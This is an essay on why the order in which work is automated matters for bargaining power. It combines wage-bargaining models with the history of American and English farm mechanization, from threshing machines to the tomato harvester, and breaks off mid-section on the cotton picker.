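# Why the Order in Which Work Is Automated Matters for Human Bargaining Power

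## What bargaining power is and how the order of automation can change it

Automation happens when a machine or program does a task that a person did before. It rarely reaches all kinds of work at once, so at any given time machines can do the work of some people but not yet that of others. If machines will eventually replace both an accountant and a harvest hand, the order matters to the two of them because the one replaced later keeps a wage for longer. Whether the order matters to everybody else is harder to say, and depends partly on what the person who still has a job can get for doing it.

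For a long time, machines were more likely to replace manual workers, such as harvest hands, than people who did cognitive work. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* describes research that compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks in each decade, and counted a task as exposed when the two closely matched. From the middle of the nineteenth century, manual tasks were by far the most exposed. Around the middle of the twentieth, as computers spread, cognitive tasks also started to become steadily more exposed. Exposure means only that a technology could do the task. The job may survive, because a job is a bundle of tasks and a machine may take over only some of them. For example, an accountant whose software enters the invoices can still argue with the tax office.

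Farm machinery replaced muscle before judgement, which makes it a case of manual-first automation. AI is now bringing cognitive-first automation, in which it drafts contracts and writes code while people still do most of the lifting, cleaning and picking.

### How a machine can lower pay before anyone buys it

Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose if you refused. How much each side would lose depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if they make no deal. A worker's outside option may be another job, and an employer's may be another worker or a machine.

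A machine that could replace a worker can lower her wage even if her employer never buys it. Suppose she adds 100 a day to the firm's income and could earn 40 elsewhere, and the employer gets nothing from the position without her. Together they are 60 better off than apart, and if they split that gain evenly, her wage is 40 plus 30, or 70. If a machine that does the same job becomes available for 70 a day, the employer could keep 30 without her. The gain from employing her then shrinks to 30, and her wage falls to 40 plus 15, or 55. If the machine costs only 40, the employer could keep 60 without her, so there is no gain left to split and her wage falls to 40.

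Automating other people's jobs can also change her wage, which is why the order matters. Suppose no machine can do her job, but machines take over the work she would do if she left, so her outside option drops to 20. Or suppose machines make the rest of the firm's work so cheap that her part now adds 140.

| Case | Worker adds | Worker's outside option | Employer keeps without her | Gain to split | Wage |
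|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Machine for her job at 70 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Machine for her job at 40 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Machines take the other jobs open to her | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Machines make the work around hers cheap | 140 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

As long as no machine can do a worker's job, her wage is the average of what she adds and what she could earn elsewhere. If she is a harvest hand and accounting is automated first, her pay rises only if cheaper office work adds more to the value of the harvest than she loses in potential earnings elsewhere as other jobs disappear and former accountants look for farm work. This formula alone does not determine which effect is larger.

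It also assumes that every outside option affects the deal, which is doubtful. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this prediction with a rival one, in which an outside option matters only if a bargainer would really take it, and the rival did well. On that reasoning, the worker and the employer would split the whole 100 equally and she would get 50, because she could get only 40 elsewhere and he would keep only 30 if he used a machine costing 70. If the machine cost 40, he would keep 60 by using it, so he would not settle for less, and her wage would drop to 40. Both accounts predict that cheap machines lower pay, but on this one expensive machines have no effect.

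Evidence from Austria also shows that a worker's fallback does not affect pay as directly as in the table. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, examines four large reforms of unemployment benefits. The standard bargaining model, of which the even split above is a simple case, implies that wages should rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. They rose by less than one cent. Benefits are only one kind of outside option, however, and a rival job offer may well matter more.

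The evidence on the employer's side fits the example better. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, modelled firms that can automate a job they have not filled. This option makes an unfilled job worth more to the firm, which strengthens its bargaining position with the person it might hire. In American industry data, when computing equipment became relatively cheaper, real wages fell more in the industries more exposed to automation. Unemployment also fell more in those industries, and vacancies rose more, so workers there seem to have lost pay without losing jobs. However, cheaper computers lead firms to buy more of them as well as making the threat of automation stronger, and these data cannot fully separate the two effects.

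Studies differ on how unions change the effect of a threat to automate. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found that American workers in more automatable jobs earned less even where firms had not adopted the technology, and that the effect was stronger in labour markets with more union activity. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found nearly the opposite in German manufacturing, where exposure to robots raised employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. Both findings can be right, because union members may have more pay to lose when an employer threatens to automate, but a strong enough union may keep the employer from using that threat.

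Whether an employer automates a job also depends on whether the wage can fall. The part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere is a worker rent, which is 30 in the example with no machine. Suppose a union contract fixes her wage at 70 and a machine costs 60. The employer buys the machine, even though the worker would have preferred to keep the job at any wage above 40. If the wage had been negotiable, it would have fallen to 50 and she would have stayed. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, model rents as fixed in this way and conclude that employers target high-rent tasks for automation. They estimate that in the United States between 1980 and 2016, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than those workers could get elsewhere, and that the lost rents made up a fifth of the relative wage decline of the groups exposed to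 it. If they are right, bargaining power helps determine the order of automation, because employers have a stronger reason to replace a group that has bargained well.

### When a group of workers can raise its pay

Workers in a trade can bargain as a group as well as individually. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall asked what happens to house-building when the plasterers strike. Builders want plasterers only because people want houses, so the most they can pay the plasterers is what the houses sell for minus all the other costs of building them. Marshall gave four conditions under which a trade can raise its pay a lot by withholding its labour.

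A trade has more bargaining power when it is hard to replace. If builders can leave out the plaster, or hire people from outside the trade who do the work well enough, plasterers' pay will not rise much.

Workers have more bargaining power when buyers want their product almost regardless of its price. In *Supply and Demand*, an economics primer from the years after the First World War, Henderson argues that British coal miners lacked this advantage. They were numerous and well organised, and a stoppage caused great inconvenience. But other countries sold coal too, and coal was a large cost for many of the industries that burned it, so a wage rise soon reduced sales of British coal.

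In Marshall's account, a trade also has more bargaining power when its wages are a small part of the total cost. Henderson's example is the steel smelters, who hardly ever went on strike but still did much better than the miners. Their wage rates were high, but their wages were a very small percentage of the cost of steel, so a raise barely affected its price.

The last condition is that the price of the other inputs can be pushed down. If the bricklayers cannot easily find other work and cannot afford to stay idle, they will accept lower pay while the plasterers hold out, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

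The British economist John Hicks later put these conditions into a formula, and found that the one about cost does not always hold. As Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, set it out, the simplest version, for the case where the other inputs are freely available at a fixed price, is

λ = σ + κ(η − σ)

Here λ is the percentage of its employment that a group loses when its wage rises by 1%, so a low λ means strong bargaining power. κ is the group's share of total cost, σ measures how easily employers can replace the group with other inputs, and η measures how sensitive the product's buyers are to its price.

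Suppose employers find it hard to replace a group of workers (σ = 0.2) and buyers are fairly sensitive to the product's price (η = 1). When its pay rises by 10%, a group that makes up 5% of costs loses 2.4% of its jobs, while a group that makes up 60% loses 6.8%, so the smaller group is better protected. If the two values are swapped, so that employers substitute easily and buyers hardly react, the small group loses 9.6% of its jobs and the large one 5.2%. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, states the general result that a small share of cost protects a group only when buyers can give up the product more easily than employers can replace the group.

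A machine that can do a trade's work raises σ, so the small share of cost that once protected the trade can become a weakness. Chirinko and Mallick also point out that Hicks treated a group's share of cost as constant, and that when it can vary, even the rule that being hard to replace gives a group leverage has exceptions. The four conditions are good guides to who has leverage, but they don't always hold.

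In a footnote, Marshall takes from the Austrian economist Böhm-Bawerk the case in which every input except one has substitutes in unlimited supply at a fixed price. The owners of the remaining input then collect everything the product sells for above the cost of the rest. Such an input is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits output because everything else has become plentiful. The plasterers in Marshall's story are scarce, so builders bid against one another for them. If AI makes office work nearly free, harvest hands could be in a similar position, but they will not stay scarce for long where former office workers can learn the job in a few weeks.

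### One group's leverage and everyone's

The plasterers' gain comes partly out of the bricklayers' pay, so one group of workers can become more powerful while workers as a whole do not. The order of automation could well produce that result, with manual workers gaining bargaining power and office workers losing it.

The bargaining power of people as a whole depends on whether production can go on without them. In the framework of *Automation and New Tasks*, automation always lowers the labour share, the part of the value added by firms that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. New tasks that people do better than machines raise it again. Full automation, in which machines can do practically all useful cognitive and physical work at lower cost than people, would remove this offsetting effect. Fortune (2026) describes a model of this end state by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo,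 in which human work earns at most what it would cost to replace with computing power, and labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. Computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, against roughly 10¹⁸ for all human brains combined. A tiny share of an enormous economy might still buy a decent living, but people would have very little bargaining power because withholding their work would barely affect production.

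People have economic leverage when they can withhold work, and political leverage when they can withhold votes, taxes, service or obedience. Some people have more of one than the other. A retired accountant can vote but has no job to walk out of, while a foreign farm worker may be able to halt a harvest without having a vote.

The two kinds of leverage are still linked, and the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* identifies tax as the link. It argues that states rich in natural resources neglect their citizens because their money does not come from taxing people's work, and that AI could put every state in that position. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht defines leverage more broadly, as the power to defend favourable arrangements. He considers whether people could keep some of it as consumers, but doubts they could if their spending money came from welfare, because whoever pays the welfare can stop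 paying.

Two questions need answers: what determines the order in which machines take over tasks, and how that order affects people's economic and political leverage. There are three main views on the effects of automating cognitive work before other work.

Manual workers may gain bargaining power for as long as machines still depend on their work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that uneven automation can move value towards the work that still depends on people.

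Automating cognitive work first may also weaken people's bargaining power sooner, because companies and governments can stop depending on a large part of the population while most manual jobs still exist.

The remaining view is that institutions, norms or the end state matter more than the order of automation. Its supporters can point to *Automation and occupational wage trends*, which estimates that if American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine occupations might have kept pace with pay in low-wage occupations until 2015 instead of falling behind.

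## How farm work was mechanized and what set the order

In the 1830s, an American farmer working with his son could plant and harvest about 15 acres of grain. By the 1890s, according to History News Network, two farmers could produce more than 250 acres of wheat with a combine, which cuts and threshes the crop in one pass. Workers at that time still picked cotton and tomatoes by hand, as they do most delicate fruit today. All of these jobs are manual, so the fact that farm machines replaced muscle before judgement doesn't explain why the tomato harvester came a century after the thresher.

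The dates below are for the United States, except that the first successful threshing machines came from Scotland.

| Task | Machine | First sold | When American farmers took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing grain | Threshing machine | 1780s | By the 1850s |
| Cutting grain | Reaper | 1833 | From the mid-1850s |
| Ploughing | Petrol tractor | Around 1900 | 1917 to the 1950s |
| Weeding between rows | General-purpose tractor | 1924 | 1930s to 1950s |
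| Picking cotton | Mechanical picker | 1940s | 1949 to the 1960s |
| Picking tomatoes for processing | Tomato harvester | 1961 | 1965 to 1968 |
| Picking delicate fruit | None in general use | – | Still largely hand work |

### Threshing and reaping

Threshing, which separates the grain from the cut stalks, was one of the easiest farm jobs to mechanize. The machine could stand in one place while people fed it, every sheaf needed the same rough treatment, and broken straw mattered little. The work could also wait until the harvest was in, so a single machine could go from farm to farm.

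According to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a typical Midwestern thresher of 1869 cost $500 to $1,000, took nine men to run, and threshed 300 to 500 bushels a day. Threshing crews charged about five cents a bushel, so even the cheapest machine had to work for at least twenty days to earn back its price, not counting wages. Few farmers had that much grain of their own, so travelling crews took over the work.

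A reaper had a harder job because it had to cross uneven ground and cut stalks that might be damp or bent. Farmers complained that the machine built by Obed Hussey, a Baltimore inventor, clogged in damp grain. Hussey made his first sale in 1833, but reapers did not become popular for almost twenty years (Olmstead, 1975, *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*). Hussey's rival Cyrus McCormick sold two in 1840 and 29 in 1843. In 1859, McCormick and his brothers sold more than 5,000 (Rhodes, 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*).

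The delay is puzzling because farmers had good reason to want a reaper. Ripe wheat has to be harvested within a few weeks, so reaping limited how much a family could usefully sow. A machine that sped up reaping made the land and the rest of the year's work more productive. But people still had to tie the cut grain into sheaves until machines that could tie knots spread in the 1880s.

### When a reaper paid for itself

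In 1966 the economic historian Paul David explained the delay by farm size and wages. A reaper costs the same whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, but the wages it saves grow with every acre. So there is a threshold acreage, A, above which buying a reaper is cheaper than hiring people to do the same work:

A = (d + r/2) × P / (w × s)

Here P is the price of the reaper, d is the share of that price lost to wear each year, r is the interest rate, w is the daily wage of a harvest hand, and s is the number of days of labour the reaper saves per acre. The formula halves the interest rate because the machine steadily loses value, so on average the farmer has only about half its price tied up in it.

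Suppose a reaper costs $150 and lasts ten years, and the interest rate is 6%. It then costs the farmer 13% of its price, or $19.50, each year. If the reaper saves 0.28 days of work per acre and a harvest hand earns $1.50 a day, the farmer saves 42 cents per acre and needs about 46 acres of grain to break even. If the wage rises to $2, he needs only about 35 acres.

These inputs are only illustrative, but the results are close to David's. He put the threshold at about 46 acres around 1850, 21 acres more than the average farm had in wheat. Over the next few years, railway building in the Midwest drew workers away and raised their wages relative to the price of reapers, while farms grew. By the mid-1850s the average farm was only about five acres below the threshold, and reaper sales rose sharply.

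Olmstead objected that the relevant acreage is the total a machine cuts, which can be more than its owner sows. He sampled purchases from McCormick's records for three years in the 1850s and found that a quarter of them were joint, usually by people with different surnames. By David's figures, two average neighbours with 25 acres each could already have passed the threshold together around 1850. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) later found a surprising number of small farmers among the early buyers, and local markets in which farmers hired or exchanged the use of reapers.

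If sharing was that easy, small farms cannot be the whole reason for the delay. Olmstead also argues that the early reaper was not good enough. David assumed that the reaper changed little between 1833 and the 1870s, but Olmstead describes a heavy, unreliable prototype that took decades to become a well-engineered machine.

Sharing had limits too, because neighbours' wheat ripens at about the same time. Most reapers still had a single owner. Farm size still mattered for later machines. Most owners of ten-foot combines in *The Combine Harvester in Missouri* thought a farmer needed at least 100 acres of small grain to justify buying one. David's model explains well when a working machine becomes worth its price, but it is less helpful for predicting how long people will take to make the machine work.

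### A tractor that could plough but not weed

Ploughing takes a lot of power but little delicacy. Forked Lightning's *What steam power and generative AI have in common* cites an estimate that ploughing accounts for about 60% of the energy needed to grow wheat. Inventors had built steam engines for ploughing by the 1830s, but the early machines weighed more than 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and cost far too much for a small farm. As late as 1900, manufacturers sold only a few thousand steam tractors a year in the United States.

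The petrol engine made a smaller tractor possible. Henry Ford's Fordson, which came out in 1917, weighed a few thousand pounds and cost less than $1,000. In January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. Yearly production rose from about 6,000 in 1918 to 99,000 by 1926.

Even a cheap tractor could not do everything a horse did. Farmers who grow corn or cotton have to kill the weeds between the rows while the crop is standing. The first tractors crushed the plants because their wheels were set at a fixed width. Gross (2017), in *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, concludes that such a tractor could not have replaced horses on a corn farm at any price. This is the case in David's formula where s is zero, meaning that the machine saves no labour on the task and no wage is high enough to make it pay.

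The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among growing row crops. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that tractors of this kind made up 38% of sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Smaller improvements made tractors more useful for other tasks. Rubber tyres let farmers use them for hauling, and a shaft that carried the engine's power to towed equipment made them better at pulling harvesters.

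Olmstead and Rhode also tried to separate the reasons tractors spread, using data on American states from 1920 to 1959. Larger farms adopted more tractors, but tractors also led farmers to take on more land. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had enlarged their farms, by about 120 acres on average. Once they account for this, growth in farm size explains only about 8% of the spread of tractors, and the fall in the cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22%.

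Most of the rest appears only as an effect of time. Olmstead and Rhode attribute much of it to better tractors, which fits the history of the Farmall, but the time effect also includes anything else that changed across the whole country, such as how much farmers knew about the machines. Their figures support the view that versatility mattered more than farm size, but do not show exactly how much it mattered.

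By 1944, according to government estimates, tractors saved 940 million hours of field work a year compared with the years around 1920, and another 760 million hours of looking after horses and mules. By 1960 the total saving had reached at least 3.44 billion hours a year, the work of about 1.7 million people. That equals 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910, so the tractor was a major cause of the decline but probably not the only one. Combines, corn pickers and hay balers also saved a lot of labour, although most of them needed a tractor to pull or power them.

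### What happened to the horses

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines did not reduce overall demand for horses. Horses pulled reapers and the first combines. Railways replaced many long-distance coach services. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But railways also brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses were needed to carry them the last few miles, so the number of horses in Britain kept growing. On American farms, the number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, 85 years after Hussey sold his first reaper.

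Early tractors also left much of the work to horses. In 1940, about four-fifths of American farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, and 53% of all farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Affection was part of the reason many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, but the main reason was that tractors could not yet do all the work.

Horses also became cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode found that the real price of a mature horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level. Feed became cheaper too, partly because the animals had been eating so much of the harvest. Around 1915, horses and mules on and off farms ate the produce of 93 million acres of American cropland, and each tractor that replaced a team freed some of that land for other crops. Tractors on the Great Plains even delayed the adoption of tractors in the South by lowering the price of horses and feed there.

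This resembles the earlier bargaining example, in which a worker keeps her job because her wage can fall when a machine becomes available. For horses, lower prices only delayed replacement, because a farmer who paid almost nothing for a horse still had to feed it, house it and spend hours looking after it. Once one tractor could plough, haul and weed, the few jobs left for a horse no longer justified keeping it. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

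The number of horses was thus a poor guide to their future. It kept rising while machines took over one task after another, because each machine left some task that needed a horse. It collapsed when a single machine could do nearly all of the tasks.

Between 1930 and 1960, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from nearly 20 million to fewer than 3 million. The number of farms dropped from more than 6.5 million to just over 3 million, and farming's share of American employment fell from 20% to 6%. Farm output still rose substantially, and output per hour of human work quadrupled. Unlike the horses, people who left the farms could take up other kinds of work.

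### Cotton and the cost of keeping pickers

Cotton shows how one task that machines cannot do may keep people employed in others. A tractor could prepare a cotton field in spring, but growers still needed many people to pick the crop in autumn. If they bought a tractor and let their workers go, many of them sharecroppers, they might not find enough pickers later. Olmstead and Rhode mention this problem, which the economic historian Warren Whatley analysed. It helps to explain why fewer than 4% of farms in Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and Kentucky had a tractor in 1940, compared with 45% on the northern plains and in the western Corn Belt.

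Cotton picking was hard to mechanize because the bolls do not all open at once, and a machine has to take the fibre without mixing in leaves and dirt. Heinicke and Grove's *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* follows the spread of the mechanical picker from 1949 to 1964. By 1970 most of the South's rural workforce had gone. The picker removed the reason for keeping workers through the rest of the year, so mechanizing this last big task had a much larger effect than the loss of picking hours alone.

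### A tomato for the machine

Before machines, workers in California picked each tomato field several times because the fruit ripened at different times. They placed the tomatoes gently into boxes that held about 50 pounds. Engineers in the 1940s were far from being able to build a machine that could tell a ripe tomato from a green one and lift it off the vine without bruising it.

Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, changed the tomato to suit a machine. UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* dates the start of his work to 1942, and the engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him in 1949 to build the harvester. Hanna selected plants whose fruit ripened together, so that a machine could cut down the plant and take everything in one pass (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010). The fruit also had to be tough, come off the stem easily, and have the right shape. UC Davis' *Remaking Tomatoes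 for Robotic Harvesters* explains that people called it the "square tomato" because its blocky form kept it from rolling off the machine.

A company was selling the tomato harvester by 1961, but growers adopted it slowly at first. That year, 25 machines picked about 0.5% of California's crop, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*. The share was still only about 1% in 1963. It rose from 20% in 1965 to 70% in 1966, and de la Peña (2013) puts it at 95% in 1968. The harvester took over nearly the whole crop within seven years of going on sale, whereas reapers had taken almost twenty years to first become popular.

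### What happened when the workers were gone

Mechanization jumped just after growers lost most of their pickers. The bracero programme, a set of agreements with Mexico that began in 1942, brought Mexican workers to American farms for a season at a time, almost half a million a year at its height. The US government ended it on December 31, 1964, mainly to improve the pay and job prospects of American farm workers.

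In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) tested whether it did. They collected records of how many Mexicans had worked in each state and checked whether wages and jobs changed more after 1964 in the states that had relied most on these workers. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in 1955.

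If farmers had gone on growing the same crops in the same way, the loss of workers should have raised pay. For a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce, Clemens and colleagues' model predicts a rise of about 12%, and still about 3% if farmers could buy more of the kind of equipment they already used. The data are inconsistent with both predictions. Wages in the most affected states grew no faster than in states that had used few braceros, and more slowly than in states that had used none. American workers did not get more of the seasonal jobs either.

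Clemens and colleagues suggest that farmers who lost workers bought a machine if one existed for their crop and grew less if not. The tomato harvester roughly doubled what one worker could harvest, and it spread at once in California but not in Ohio, where growers had not lost their workers. Output fell in five of the six crops that had no machine, including asparagus and strawberries. The study's evidence on these adjustments is weaker than its evidence on wages because it comes from a few crops and states.

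The sharp loss of congressional support for the bracero programme in 1963 came from states that did not use braceros, while representatives of the states that relied on them kept backing it. These votes do not support the possible objection that the machines came first and farm states let the programme die because they no longer needed it.

*Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (Working Immigrants, 2017) summarizes an older study of winter melons, which no machine could pick. The economist Donald Wise estimated that wages for this crop rose by 67% while output fell by 23%. The number of American workers rose to about two and a half times its former level, but total employment fell. The rise in pay is compatible with the very different result that Clemens and colleagues found, because they measured average farm wages across whole states and melons are only one crop. Their model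 also allows pay to rise where there is no machine, until farmers give up the crop and use the land for something else.

### Whether scarce labour leads to new machines

The tomato harvester was already on sale when the workers left, so it shows only that scarcity can make farmers adopt an existing machine. In 1970 the economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan argued that scarcity also leads people to invent new technology, a theory known as induced innovation. They compared the United States, where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, with Japan, where the opposite was true. The United States developed machines that let one person work more land, while Japan developed seeds and fertilizers that got more out of each acre.

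The theory is plausible but not obviously right. Scarce labour raises the value of machines that replace workers, but it lowers the value of tools that make workers more productive, because there are fewer people to use them. Two countries also differ in many ways besides the price of labour, so comparing them cannot establish cause.

The end of the bracero programme is a better test, because it affected some crops much more than others. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used the text of patents to match inventions to 16 crops. Foreign workers had done 55% of the seasonal work in lettuce but only 2% in tobacco. Between 1948 and 1985, American inventors received 2,563 patents for harvesting and mowing these crops.

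After 1964, the number of patents a year was 3.3% higher for each additional percentage point of a crop's labour that had been foreign. Before then, patents had followed similar trends for crops that used more foreign labour and crops that used less. The difference peaked within three or four years and lasted for at least fifteen. The quick response suggests that some inventions were already nearly ready, but that cannot explain why the effect lasted so long.

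San also compared different tasks on the same crops. Patents for harvesting, which took about half of all labour hours, increased by 3.1% for each point of foreign labour. Patents for cultivating, which took about a quarter, increased by only 0.9%, and there was no clear effect on patents for preparing the soil. Inventors therefore seem to have concentrated on the tasks where the missing workers had been most needed.

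However, a patent does not always lead to a working machine. Lettuce had relied on foreign workers more than any other crop in San's sample, yet its growers had no harvester comparable to the one for tomatoes when the programme ended. Labour scarcity also did not start the work on the tomato harvester, since Hanna began breeding his tomato the year the first braceros arrived, more than two decades before they left.

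Farmers did not gain from being pushed into mechanizing, either. San found that, in states that used braceros, land values in the counties that had depended most on them fell relative to other counties and did not recover. Farmers had been slow to buy harvesters because hiring workers was more profitable, and they lost money when that labor was no longer available.

### Why a ranking by skill does not fit

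Forked Lightning presents a version of the idea that farm jobs were mechanized in order from least to most skilled, though the actual order was not that simple. In its version, power was the bottleneck for grain and precision is the bottleneck for fruit. Picking fruit takes fine control of the hands and a quick judgement of whether the fruit is ripe and undamaged, even though it looks simple. The difference in bottlenecks explains why grain came before strawberries, and why better computer vision is now making it possible to automate picking strawberries and blueberries.

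Picking a tomato by hand takes much the same skill whether it will be canned or sold fresh, so skill does not explain why canning tomatoes were mechanized first. Machines took over the harvest of canning tomatoes within a few years because breeders had developed plants that ripened at the same time, so nobody had to choose which tomatoes to pick. The machines were still too rough for tomatoes sold fresh, where bruises matter, so people kept picking those by hand.

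Neither pay nor simplicity determined the order in which farm work was mechanized. Braceros picked tomatoes, lettuce and strawberries for low wages, but in 1965 growers could replace them with machines only in the tomato fields. Low pay did not protect the tomato pickers, even though replacing low-paid workers saves an employer the least. Strawberry picking is simpler work than ploughing, yet machines replaced ploughmen while strawberries were still picked by hand.

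Farm work could be mechanized only where a machine was physically able to do it, and that range grew as engineers improved machines and breeders changed crops. Within that range, the order depended on whether a machine cost less than the workers it would replace, which could change suddenly when those workers were no longer available. An observer in 1960 who knew only how hard each crop was to pick could have guessed that tomatoes would be mechanized before strawberries. But to predict that machines would harvest nearly all of California's canning tomatoes by 1968, the observer would also have had to foresee the vote in Congress that reduced the supply of farm workers.

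## What mechanization did to the power of farm people

Machines changed the bargaining power of farm labourers, tenants and owners in different ways. English labourers lost their winter work to the threshing machine and had little to bargain with afterwards. In the American South, planters who had worked hard to keep their sharecroppers from leaving stopped needing them. Many owners also left farming, but those who stayed kept a great deal of political power.

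### English labourers and the threshing machine

Large English farms around 1800 relied on hired labourers, who spent much of the winter threshing grain by hand and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Caprettini and Voth (2020) report in *Rage against the Machines* that winter unemployment in 1834 was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. The machines made no difference to unemployment in summer, when nobody threshed.

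Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents over two years. Labourers burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing, according to Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots Workers and Threshing Machines in the 1830s* (2019). Above all, they attacked threshing machines, 514 of them in the second half of 1830.

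Labourers had other reasons to riot that year, including a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, such as farm sale notices, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. Across the 9,674 parishes in their data, riots occurred in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

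This comparison could be misleading, because farmers who feared a riot may not have bought a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, something that affects how many machines a parish had but should not affect riots in any other way. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish had similar population density, poor relief and unrest before 1830, but those with heavy soil had far fewer Swing riots. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

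The number of riots each machine caused is much less clear. The soil comparison implies about 6.5 extra riots per recorded machine, while the simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4. Missing records could account for much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of these. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, the soil comparison would imply only about 0.7 riots per actual machine.

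Machines seem to have provoked less rioting where labourers could find other work nearby. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers there could leave instead of fighting. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Both results make sense if losing a job is worse for people with nothing to fall back on. However, the soil instrument is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so these results are only correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive.

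Labourers who could no longer threaten to stop threshing could still threaten to burn barns, but the state punished them severely. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of them but hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia.

The rioters may have delayed the machines. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, but the published article leaves this finding out, so the evidence is weak. Historians have also linked the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men with property the vote. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. In the meantime, the Poor Law of 1834 made it harder for people fit to work to get relief outside a workhouse.

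### Sharecroppers and the planters who needed them

Sharecroppers in the American South farmed a landlord's plot in return for part of the crop. Cotton planters depended on them to pick the crop in autumn, even where a tractor could do the spring work. This should have put sharecroppers in a strong bargaining position, but planters tried to make sure their workers could earn very little elsewhere.

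*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2013) describes how planters did this. Some laws forbade planters to hire each other's workers, and others made it a crime to be unemployed and homeless. By 1900 most Southern states had used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away from Black citizens. Planters also offered their workers protection from white violence, which was valuable to people the law did not protect. Sharecroppers had some leverage because a landlord's reputation for violence affected his ability to attract tenants. The Mississippi planter LeRoy Percy even resisted the Ku Klux Klan to protect his workers. But planters kept most of the gains from their dependence on these workers.

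The Mississippi flood of 1927 weakened planters' hold on their workers. The river broke through the levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. Red Cross camps took in 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, and local planters effectively controlled these camps. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and planters could apply to have their workers sent back, but many families still went north.

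Hornbeck and Naidu followed 163 counties from 1900 to 1970, comparing flooded counties with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. By 1930, the Black share of the population in flooded counties had fallen by about a seventh relative to the others. By 1940, the value of farm equipment in flooded counties had grown by 46% to 81% more, depending on which other differences the comparison accounts for.

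The loss of workers is a more likely explanation for the gap than the flood's destruction of equipment, which might have led farmers to buy better tools. If new tools had caused the gap, it should have appeared quickly and then closed as other farmers replaced their own, but it kept widening. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed no similar change.

Planters did not welcome this modernization. Land values in flooded counties did not jump after the flood, which suggests that buyers did not expect machines to make the land more profitable. Sharecroppers' labour was clearly worth a lot to planters, but the sharecroppers who stayed may not have gained from the shortage. There are no county wage records for the period, and white newcomers replaced many of those who had left, so the total population hardly changed. Leaving let people escape a bad bargain, but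 it also pushed planters towards farming without them.

Government policy then made tenants easier to replace. In the 1930s, the federal government paid landowners to grow less cotton. Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, argues that this made rights to land more valuable without guaranteeing tenants a share, and that policy and the Depression together made pickers easier to find at harvest. Landlords began to replace tenants and mules with wage workers and tractors well before they could buy a mechanical cotton picker.

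### Whether the cotton picker pushed people out

Millions of people stopped picking cotton after the Second World War, and economists disagree about whether machines displaced them or they left for better jobs. The answer matters because a worker who leaves for a better job has more bargaining power than one whose landlord tells him to go.

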